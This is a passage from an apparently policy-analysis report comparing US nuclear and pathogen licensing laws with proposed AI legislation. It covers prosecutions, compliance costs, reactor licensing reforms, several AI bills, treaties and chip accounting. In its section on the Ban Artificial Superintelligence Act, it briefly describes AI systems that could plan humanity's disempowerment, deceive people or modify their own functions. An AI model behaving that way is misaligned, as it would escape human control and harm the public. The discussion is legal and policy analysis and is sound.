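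| Oakley, the Los Alamos couple | Disclosing Restricted Data | 42 U.S.C. 2274 | No |
| Ho | Unauthorized help with production abroad | 42 U.S.C. 2077 and 2272 | Yes |
| Geisen, Siemaszko | False statements | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | No |

Ho's conviction is the only one in the table under section 2272, and he never possessed any nuclear material. If a court has recently convicted someone under that section for unlicensed possession alone, the case has attracted very little attention.

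The gap is not very surprising. Someone who steals or sells plutonium has also committed a crime under section 831, which has a higher maximum sentence than unlicensed possession and a broader definition of nuclear material. A company that does something its license doesn't allow, as International Isotopes did, usually receives a civil penalty. Few people have enriched uranium and no license but no plan to sell it or do harm. The pathogen cases do include people like this, because anyone with castor beans and a recipe can make ricin.

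### What the small number of cases shows

There are four obvious explanations for so few possession cases. The threat of prison may deter people, or few people may want the material. The authorities may be missing most offenders, or they may be catching them but charging them with other crimes.

The last explanation is certainly part of the answer, as the table shows, but it applies mainly to nuclear material and to the period before 2003. It explains much less about ricin, since prosecutors do use section 175b against people who make it.

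The cases are also good evidence that detection of outsiders is poor. Gibbs went to a hospital, Milzman showed his ricin to a resident adviser in his dormitory, Harris's supplier became suspicious of him, Kurtz called for an ambulance, and Ebisawa offered uranium to an agent who was investigating drugs. None of these cases began with an inspection. A person who made ricin, told nobody and did not fall ill would probably not appear in any statistic, and the cases cannot be used to estimate how many such people there are.

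Nuclear material is different because plants must account for it. If someone removed a significant amount from a licensed facility, the measured stocks should fall short of the records, so a lack of prosecutions is better evidence of a lack of thefts. The evidence is still imperfect, because small losses can fall within measurement error and American accounts don't cover material from Burma.

Deterrence is the hardest of the four to isolate, because neither a person the law deters nor a person who never wanted plague bacteria leaves a trace. The Gibbs episode doesn't isolate it, even though possession of the most dangerous pathogens dropped out of the criminal law for 14 years. For nearly all that time nobody had noticed the gap, so anyone the law deterred would have remained deterred. The public knew of it for only ten months before Congress closed it, which is too short a time, with too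 few cases, to measure a change.

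## What have the two regimes cost lawful research and industry?

Lawful holders spend money and time complying with both regimes, although prosecutors rarely charge them with crimes. The select agent rules made research on dangerous pathogens slower and more expensive, and some laboratories gave it up. Nuclear licensing is slow and expensive too, but it explains only part of why American utilities stopped ordering reactors.

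### Fewer papers per dollar

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the main attempt to measure the effect on science. It compares papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus published before and after the two laws. The control is *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The paper counts publications, authors and newcomers, tracks which institutions wrote papers together, and calculates how many papers each million dollars of US research funding produced.

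Most of these measures improved. The numbers of papers and authors rose after 2002, and more institutions worked together. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), the field saw neither the mass exodus nor the control by a few "gatekeeper" institutions that some scientists had predicted. But authors also left the field faster than before, unlike *Klebsiella* authors, and each dollar of funding produced far fewer papers. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) gives the averages.

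| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, without any new rules. If the same trend affected all three organisms, the increase beyond that trend is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

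Even those figures probably overstate the laws' effect. Federal funding for biodefense surged after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in funding tends to pay for buildings and training before it produces papers. Morse, a CDC scientist who helped design the first select agent rules, adds that the study did not adjust for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities' increasing use of grants to pay salaries. The rules at the time were the same for anthrax and Ebola, yet the cost of anthrax papers rose far more. Ebola laboratories already worked at the highest level of containment and may have had less to change, but factors other than the rules may also have contributed to the difference.

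After 2002, American researchers wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues but fewer anthrax papers. The anthrax decline occurred only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, and the possession rules don't apply to that work.

Individual scientists ran into obstacles. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, had spent nine months trying to get a German institute to send a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier. Hensley also said that new staff waited six to nine months to enter a containment laboratory, compared with about a month in 1998. The Army has its own security rules on top of the select agent program's, so the program was not responsible for all of these delays.

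### Why laboratories left

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that CDC, in its December 2002 draft rule, estimated the rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one $23,400 to $730,400 in the first year. By September 2009, 388 institutions were registered. Either CDC's estimate of the number of institutions was far too high or many holders got rid of their agents first.

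Between 2009 and the end of 2024, the program lost about 35 percent of its 13,609 approved people and 41 percent of its institutions. Some of the decline is harmless. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the list of regulated agents, reports that the government shortened it from 79 agents in 2008 to 66 after President Obama's 2010 order. A laboratory that worked only with a delisted agent no longer needed to register.

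Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked researchers, safety officers, diagnostic laboratories and companies what compliance had cost them. They spoke to too few people to say how common each problem was, but the answers were specific:

- One researcher spent 20 to 25 percent of his time on administration.
- Graduate students who worked with select agents took one to two years longer than average to finish their degrees.
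- Background and suitability checks for Tier 1 staff could cost more than $2,000 a person.
- Maintaining security equipment cost about as much as buying it.
- After the Dugway anthrax failure, laboratories had to prove that their methods for killing agents worked. This cost from about $100,000 to several million dollars, and the money came out of research budgets.

Some institutions stopped hiring foreign researchers because they could not afford to pay them during the long wait for clearance. Many cut the number of people with access or ended visiting scientist programs, which leaves fewer people who could steal an agent but also fewer who learn to work with one safely.

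Companies that develop vaccines and drugs coped better. Many hired contract laboratories that were already registered, and these laboratories passed their security costs on to the government, which funds most of this work. A registered industry can therefore look healthy even though taxpayers pay for its regulation.

Twenty-seven institutions left the program in 2015 and another 16 in 2016. The reasons they gave included a change in research focus and a wish to reduce paperwork, so the number of withdrawals is only a rough measure of the program's burden.

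The National Research Council (2009), which advises the government on science, reviewed the program in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*. At one research center in New England, only about two of the 20 students who began the training and clearance process finished it. The council thought the FBI's check was adequate but wanted people with an old conviction to be able to argue that the conviction no longer mattered. It also asked federal agencies to pay for laboratory security separately instead of leaving laboratories to find the money.

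Its sharpest criticism was of the requirement to count vials. Bacteria multiply, so a thief can take an invisible amount from a vial, grow a new culture and leave the count unchanged. The council called these inventories unreliable and recommended recording who had access to which agents instead. For toxins, which don't multiply, it would have kept the counts. Counting vials of bacteria added little security, and a cheaper rule would have worked better.

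### Destroyed collections

The National Research Council also learned of researchers at several institutions who had destroyed their select agents to avoid the cost and inconvenience of the program. Two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, later surveyed their colleagues and documented 13 cases of laboratories destroying viruses, bacteria or fungi, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Imperiale warned that the survey could not show how widespread the practice was and might underestimate it.

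Losing a stored culture is harder to reverse than canceling a project, because a culture collected during an outbreak decades ago may be the only record of that strain. Scientists used old influenza collections to understand the 2009 pandemic strain.

The rules may not have caused all of the losses. The program tried to transfer unwanted collections elsewhere, and Morse points out that laboratories also lost collections before the rules, when money ran out. Some curators may have had no use for their old vials and taken the new law as a reason to discard them.

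### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

No American utility ordered a reactor between 1978 and 2008. Utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. President Trump blamed the NRC for the decline in a May 2025 executive order. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

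The dates do not fit that explanation well. The NRC opened in 1975, after orders had begun to fall, and the Three Mile Island accident came in 1979, after the last order. The NRC also can authorize only reactors that someone applies to build. Electricity demand, which had been growing by about 7 percent a year, grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities found they had planned too many plants. High interest rates then made it very expensive to borrow for a project that might take ten years.

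Licensing made nuclear plants more expensive to build. The NRC changed its requirements while plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island, and builders had to redo finished work while interest built up on their loans. The cost of regulation at these plants cannot be separated from the cost of borrowing.

In March 2008, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors, and they got their license in February 2012 after a review of about four years. Construction took more than a decade. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than double the original estimate. The V.C. Summer project in South Carolina, which used the same reactor design, got its license a few weeks after Vogtle, but its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

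Between 2015 and 2018 the NRC licensed reactors at six more sites, but none of those projects began construction in the years that followed. Natural gas had become cheap, and the problems at Vogtle and Summer frightened investors.

Political opposition also stopped some plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and received a full operating license in 1989, but it never sold electricity commercially because the state and county opposed it and refused to help plan an evacuation. Licensing rules gave the state and county some of their leverage, because the NRC had required emergency plans after Three Mile Island.

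Fees are a smaller problem for big plants than for new designs. Congress makes the NRC recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each reactor, which is modest for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. Applicants have paid about $300 per hour of staff review time, so a slow review raises their fees as well as delaying them. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million on its first design and its application, which NRC staff took about three and a half years to review. Its first customers, a group of towns in the western United States, canceled their project in 2023 when the expected price of the power rose.

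These cases don't include companies that never applied for a license. The old licensing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so anyone with a different design had to ask for exemptions, and some engineers with promising designs may have given up. Licensing probably discouraged new kinds of reactors more than familiar ones.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to review applications more efficiently, decide on new reactors faster and plan for very small ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Congress also lowered the hourly fee for companies applying to build advanced reactors and told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

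According to Power Magazine, the May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and limited the time for its decisions to 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for the continued operation of an existing one. Applicants previously had no such guarantee.

In March 2026 the NRC finished a licensing framework called Part 53, more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The framework covers any type of reactor, so companies with unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which took effect in May, loosened the procedures for hearings that the agency must hold on certain license applications even when nobody objects.

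NRC officials planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July and said in March that they would meet Executive Order 14300's deadline of November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The September edition of Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists separately the rules that the NRC is still writing but no longer includes under the order.

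The NRC (2026) says it is becoming faster without sacrificing safety. It is too early to tell whether that is true, because a weak review may cause no visible problem until a reactor has run for years. The agency is also cutting inspection hours, so it will have less chance of noticing such problems. A faster license will not solve the problems that Vogtle and Summer had. If companies with quick approvals still don't build, that will be good evidence that licensing was never the main obstacle.

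### Fear of prison or cost of compliance?

Scientists feared prosecution in the early years. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes alarm among prominent scientists after the first cases. It also describes a defendant who had faced prison and was left with a record that could end his hopes of a military career. The Butler prosecution added to the alarm.

But researchers have mostly complained about things other than criminal penalties. In a 2006 study cited by Morse, they objected to the expense, the time, the tedious inventories and the barriers to working with foreigners. When they did mention punishment, they usually meant fines or damage to their careers. Several veterinary laboratories left the program partly because they worried about penalties for paperwork mistakes, according to Berger and colleagues, but such mistakes are not crimes under section 175b.

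The Tier 1 rules of 2012 added security and staff monitoring requirements but created no new crime. Several public health and veterinary laboratories still gave up their Tier 1 status or left the program, so the cost of compliance was enough to change behavior without any increase in the risk of prison.

The criminal law still matters because it removes the option of not complying. Without the possession offense, a scientist who disliked the paperwork could have left the vials in the freezer and not registered. The offense left three lawful choices: register, give the vials to someone who had registered, or destroy them. Similarly, a company that thinks a reactor review is taking too long cannot start building without approval. This can work without many people fearing prison. The burden that lawful holders notice is getting and keeping permission, and the same would probably be true for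 AI developers.

### When losing activity is the purpose

Defenders of the select agent program can reply that Congress intended some of these losses. Every laboratory that gives up plague bacteria is one fewer place for a thief to steal them or a careless worker to release them, and a laboratory that can't afford an alarm should not have them. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, although scientists who had quit the field in frustration were presumably less likely to take part.

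The safety record fits this argument but does not prove it. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and had one confirmed loss, during shipping, in 3,412 transfers. No comparable figures exist from before the rules. The National Research Council noted that a security program's value is very hard to measure because nothing happens when it succeeds. It asked for an independent evaluation to replace what it called "dueling anecdotes".

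A better objection is that compliance costs push out the laboratories with the least money, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. The researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked at a well-funded Army laboratory. Some unregistered veterinary laboratories also stopped testing for select agents, which could delay the discovery of an outbreak.

After the health department made the seemingly sensible decision to list the SARS virus in 2012, many researchers closed their SARS programs and moved to unlisted organisms. Seven years later, a related virus caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody knows whether the abandoned research would have helped, but the government had no way to measure that loss when it made the decision.

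The defenders' reply is weaker for reactors. Having fewer laboratories that hold plague may be a goal in itself, but Congress has wanted a private nuclear power industry since 1954. A reactor that is too dangerous to run should not get a license, and the public loses nothing when it is refused one. But the public is worse off when a safe reactor is lost because the review took too long, and Congress admitted in the ADVANCE Act that this had been happening.

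## Have AI proposals copied these laws?

In 2024, Congress told the NRC to license reactors faster, while some members of Congress and at least one advocacy group drafted AI controls that resemble nuclear licensing. Four US proposals since then have borrowed from the nuclear or pathogen laws, and none has been enacted. One copies nearly the whole permit system, while the other three copy parts of it and differ on which act should be a crime.

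### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill is structured much like the Atomic Energy Act. Nobody could get permission to build superintelligence, just as no private person can get a license for an atomic bomb. Advanced systems short of superintelligence would be treated more like reactors. Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once and stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build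 or sell such systems. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The threshold is a tenth of the usual 10^26. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023, so the pause would probably apply well beyond the few largest developers.

People who broke the bill's ban or pause would face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, calls this "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That is wrong for building a bomb, which carries a minimum sentence of 25 years, longer than the bill's maximum. Unlicensed possession of plutonium normally carries up to ten years. The 20-year figure does match the penalty for a related crime, helping a terrorist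 group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a weapons program.

The bill is closer to nuclear law in how it treats attempts, because its penalties also cover anyone who tries to violate or get around the bans. With uranium, an attempt is fairly easy to recognize, since the buyer has ordered a particular substance. But a company trying to build superintelligence would buy the same chips and start the same kind of training run as a company trying to build a somewhat better chatbot. To tell the two apart, prosecutors would have to rely on what staff wrote about their aims, or on the size of the run.

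A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The NRC's strongest sanction is revoking a license, which does not dissolve the company.

**What counts as superintelligence.** The sponsors' summary defines it as a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or one that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. In Stan's account of the bill text, the bar is higher: the system must beat human performance in most domains. The difference could decide a case. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that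 companies are already selling what the bill bans.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, or modifying their own functions. Nearly any chatbot can deceive someone. A ban on a set of abilities would give defendants many more grounds to challenge a charge than the select agent rules, which list each agent by name. Even under those rules, the ricin charge against Gibbs failed over an outdated citation.

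The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, much as the select agent program directs the disposal of agents when a laboratory loses its registration.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, citing promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards. The bill would replace those promises with a criminal law. Some current employees of AI companies support it, but Cappelletti reported that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, praised them for raising the issue but asked for a more measured approach.

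### A crime that begins with a refusal

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct bill proposed that December, would have made it a crime only to knowingly deploy a model after the government had prohibited its deployment. The maximum sentence would have been ten years in prison, the same as for unlicensed uranium.

A new office in the Commerce Department would have overseen models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to run a test designed by the office and submit the results. The test would have measured whether the model made a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack easier. The office could then have opened a review, which it would have had to finish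 within 90 days, and prohibited the release if it found the risks insufficiently controlled. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

Under the 2024 bill, a model would have been lawful unless the office objected, whereas nuclear law prohibits covered activities until the Commission permits them. The bill did not require developers to wait for an answer, although the Secretary could have set timelines by rule.

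The bill required owners to register any data center able to perform 10^20 operations a second, but they had to report only its location and the owner's name, not how many chips it had or who was renting them. Running nonstop at that speed, a data center would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so the definition covered sites that could train a covered model quickly. Chip sellers and cloud companies had to check the identity of their foreign customers, but not of their American ones.

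Every other breach, including failing to report a data center, carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, nearly three times the NRC's daily maximum.

A developer who released a model after the office refused permission could go to prison, but one who never told the office about the model could only be fined, because the office would not have prohibited its release. Under the pathogen law, failing to register is itself a crime.

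### A permit for every stage

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published the closest copy of the older regimes, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a model bill, a draft for legislators to adopt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

A new agency would have sorted AI systems into tiers. Those below 10^24 operations would have faced no restrictions at first. Developers of systems in the next tier would have had to register their training plans and test for dangerous abilities every month. The *high-concern* tier would have required separate permits for the hardware, the training run, the model weights and the deployment.

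Each permit was as narrow as a select agent certificate. A hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and a permit to hold weights covered one set of weights. The draft also let the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year, suspend permits and seize model weights. These powers go further than the recapture power in nuclear law.

The felonies carried 10 to 25 years, a heavier range than for unlicensed uranium. They included training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and ignoring an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, disliked that this gave developers who expected a refusal a reason not to apply. The 2024 Senate bill had the same flaw, probably because defying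 an official's direct order looks worse than failing to fill in a form. But under both the nuclear and pathogen laws, the people inspectors cannot find are those who never applied, so a licensing law most needs a serious penalty for not applying.

Mowshowitz also worried about the agency's discretion over applications. Panels of three randomly chosen judges would score each one, partly on the applicant's reputation and resources. A company could meet every stated requirement and still be refused, and officials could use that discretion to favor established firms or punish a company the administration disliked. The nuclear and pathogen agencies have discretion too, but they mostly apply published technical standards that took decades to develop.

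Models with publicly released weights scored poorly because developers earned credit for plans to trace users, prevent misuse and shut a system down, and nobody can do these things once strangers have copies of the weights. The draft did not allow the agency to refuse such models automatically, but Mowshowitz did not see how a high-concern model with public weights could qualify.

### Evaluation in the Energy Department

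Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's connection with nuclear law is mostly its choice of agency. The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, would test the most capable AI models, in some cases in secret.

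Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the program in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model, including by publishing its weights, unless they complied. The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no prison term. The 2024 bill made that amount the maximum.

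Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also develop options in case superintelligence seems likely, including nationalization, which would be a return to the 1946 model of government monopoly. The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This is a stricter limit than the 1954 act put on adding a new nuclear material. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

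Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office lists the same evaluation program in its summary of a broader technology bill, so the program could advance even if S. 2938 does not.

| Proposal | Training | Release | Holding chips or weights | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years for developing superintelligence or breaking the pause | Up to 20 years for superintelligence | No separate crime in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years for attempts and circumvention |
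| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | No crime | Up to 10 years, but only after an official prohibition | No crime | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Center for AI Policy model bill | 10 to 25 years after a refusal; misdemeanor for improving a frontier model without a permit | 10 to 25 years for breaking permit conditions; misdemeanor for use without a permit | Permit required | 10 to 25 years for lying on an application; misdemeanor for sabotaging a test score |
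| S. 2938 | No crime | Fine of at least $1 million a day | No crime | The same fine for refusing to take part |

The three bills from members of Congress focus on building or releasing a model. Only the advocacy group's draft requires permission simply to possess the hardware or the weights, as the nuclear and pathogen laws centrally do for their materials. But none of the crimes Mowshowitz describes in that draft is possession alone.

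### Could the old laws already reach AI?

An administration might try to license AI under the existing nuclear or pathogen statutes. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, considered this in a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which ranks eleven groups of legal powers by how useful they might be. The Defense Production Act and export controls come first. The memorandum rates use of the Atomic Energy Act "somewhat unlikely" and use of the select agent program, which it ranks last, "unlikely".

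The nuclear argument relies on controls over Restricted Data, not uranium. Restricted Data is the category of secret weapons information that Roy Oakley went to prison for disclosing. Information can be Restricted Data even if no government employee leaked it, so a capable model might generate some by reasoning from public sources. The Energy Department already runs a permit system for access to Restricted Data. It could declare by rule that any model failing certain safety tests is likely to produce such data, and that its developer therefore needs a permit. The Attorney General could ask a court to block a developer who refused to get one.

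The memorandum identifies two weak points in the theory. A rule that blocks publication in advance is a *prior restraint*, which courts rarely accept under the First Amendment. The government might also struggle to show that a developer had reason to believe the model would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Even if the theory survived, the Atomic Energy Act would fit nuclear secrets much better than other dangers, such as a model that is excellent at hacking but useless at physics.

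The pathogen argument starts from the health department's power to set safeguards that keep listed agents away from terrorists and other criminals. Some lawyers think this power is broad enough to make companies that synthesize DNA screen their orders. Read even more broadly, it could let the department regulate AI models that help people make the agents. But the department has read its power narrowly, and it lacks the staff and expertise to oversee frontier models in general. If it tried, courts would probably hold that it had exceeded its authority. The memorandum suggests that the department could, at most, run a scheme for specialized models used in tasks such as drug discovery and gene editing.

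A related theory relies on the biological weapons ban in section 175, which covers knowingly helping a foreign state or organization acquire such weapons. The government can sue to prevent a violation, so it could in principle ask a judge to block the release of a model that would help weapon makers. Nobody has tried this against a general-purpose tool, and it isn't clear that a developer who knows a model *could* help a terrorist is "knowingly" helping one.

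The memorandum concludes that existing powers cannot support a full licensing system, and its argument looks sound. Stretching any of these powers also became harder in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

### How a treaty becomes a crime

Some people support criminal licensing because they want an international agreement on AI. A treaty binds governments, and in the United States it does not by itself allow a prosecutor to charge anyone, so a treaty aimed at private conduct usually requires each government to pass a criminal law.

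Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. The United States joined in 1975, but Congress did not pass the corresponding criminal law, section 175, until 1990. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which dates from 1980, is more specific. Members must make theft and certain other misuse of nuclear material serious crimes, and must prosecute or extradite any suspect they find. Section 831 implements these requirements in the United States.

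UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, to pass laws banning terrorists and other private actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also requires domestic controls such as material accounting and border checks. The Council can impose such duties without each government's consent, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. An AI version would therefore need both the United States and China to agree to it, or at least not veto it.

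The model has attractions for AI. Private companies do most frontier development, so a government that signed an AI treaty would need domestic law to make them comply with it. A licensing agency would also have records to show foreign inspectors, and an extradition duty would make it harder for a developer to escape the law by moving abroad. The Sanders bill takes up this idea by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

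Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Past practice doesn't settle whether domestic law or a treaty should come first. Congress licensed nuclear material long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but it made biological weapons a crime 15 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. An agreement on AI looks remote for now. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

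Treaty crimes also have two known weaknesses. First, they can apply to people they weren't meant for, because legislators tend to copy a treaty's broad language. Congress did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and prosecutors used the resulting crime against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The second and more serious weakness is that criminal law restrains private people but not the government. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. A state that outlawed private superintelligence could likewise develop its own in secret.

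### Is AI too general for the comparison?

Opponents of the nuclear analogy argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to plutonium. Enriched uranium has a few uses and a few hundred serious users, while people use the same AI model to write software, translate contracts and look for new drugs. When licensing held up a reactor, the utility could burn gas instead, but a delayed AI model might have no good substitute for any of these jobs. Casar conceded part of this, saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that the technology could lead to medical breakthroughs.

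Supporters can answer that Congress has already regulated a small part of a general-purpose field by licensing work with a few dozen organisms and toxins rather than all of biology. A threshold of 10^26 operations is meant to single out a handful of models in the same way. The Center for AI Policy's draft offered a form of under two pages for uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, and the 2024 Senate bill limited its tests to five kinds of threat.

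The answer works for the ordinary AI industry but helps little with frontier models. A laboratory that studies yeast has no need of plague bacteria, so a ban on plague doesn't hinder its work. In a frontier model, the abilities that help a vaccine researcher and the ones that help a weapon maker are in the same file, and nobody has a reliable way to remove only the dangerous ones. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the short form, since a developer's stated purpose reveals little about what a model can do.

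Sanders and Casar don't dispute that AI is general. They define superintelligence by its ability across many domains, so the breadth that critics cite as a reason not to restrict AI is the sponsors' reason for banning its strongest form. The disagreement is about whether people could keep control of a system that outperformed them at most things. If they could, a ban would give up an enormous benefit, and atomic weapons would be a bad precedent. If they couldn't, the system's many potential uses would matter little.

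The generality objection also weakens the nuclear comparison more than it weakens the case for licensing. Governments require permission for new medicines, aircraft and restaurants without comparing them to nuclear material. Casar's favorite comparison is with a food truck, which he says is more heavily regulated than cutting-edge AI. Supporters who want an agency to approve models before release could rely on those examples. They need the nuclear and pathogen laws only if they also want to imprison people for building or keeping a model that has not hurt anyone. To justify that, they would have to show that the model is dangerous before anyone releases it.

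## Could AI chips and data centers be registered and accounted for like nuclear material?

An agency could register the largest AI data centers about as easily as nuclear power plants. Tracking the chips inside them would be harder. Nuclear inspectors check whether enough material to make a bomb is missing. A similar check on chips would have to be accurate to a small fraction of 1 percent to rule out a secret frontier training run.

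### How chips compare with plutonium and uranium

Very few companies can make AI chips, as Belfield's count of manufacturers suggested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, gives the details in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Nvidia designed about half of the chips sold so far. Outside China, a regulator could compile a nearly complete list of new chips from a handful of companies' sales records. China is the main gap because Huawei, which accounted for about 6 percent of chips in 2025, has its own supply chain there.

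Chips are also much bulkier than plutonium in the quantities that matter. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a large soda can. Fifty thousand chips would cost $1.7 billion at the 2022 price of Nvidia's H100, and each draws about 1,000 watts. A data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the site would need around 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 American homes use.

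AI chips are much harder to find in storage than in use. Epoch AI tracks large data centers from satellite images and permits, without their owners' cooperation, but a chip in a crate looks like any other electronics. Plutonium, by contrast, draws no power in a vault, but it gives off radiation that a border detector can pick up if a smuggler hasn't shielded it well.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A register that covered only these companies would miss the other 29 percent, which is still a lot of hardware.

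Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so material that a government loses track of stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. AI chips are useful at the frontier for about four years, based on Epoch AI's finding of a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Belfield concludes that countries and companies cannot stockpile chips and must keep buying them, which gives the seller continuing power over the buyer. But old chips still work, only more slowly and less efficiently than new ones.

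The chips are also harmless in themselves, and most of them are not used for frontier AI. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is used for tasks like choosing which videos and advertisements to show people. A register of AI chips would therefore mostly list holders that no regulator worries about.

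### How material accounting works

Material accounting is like checking a till against its receipts. At regular intervals a plant stops, measures everything it has, and compares the result with its records:

*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 990. It should have 510 left. If it measures 507, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

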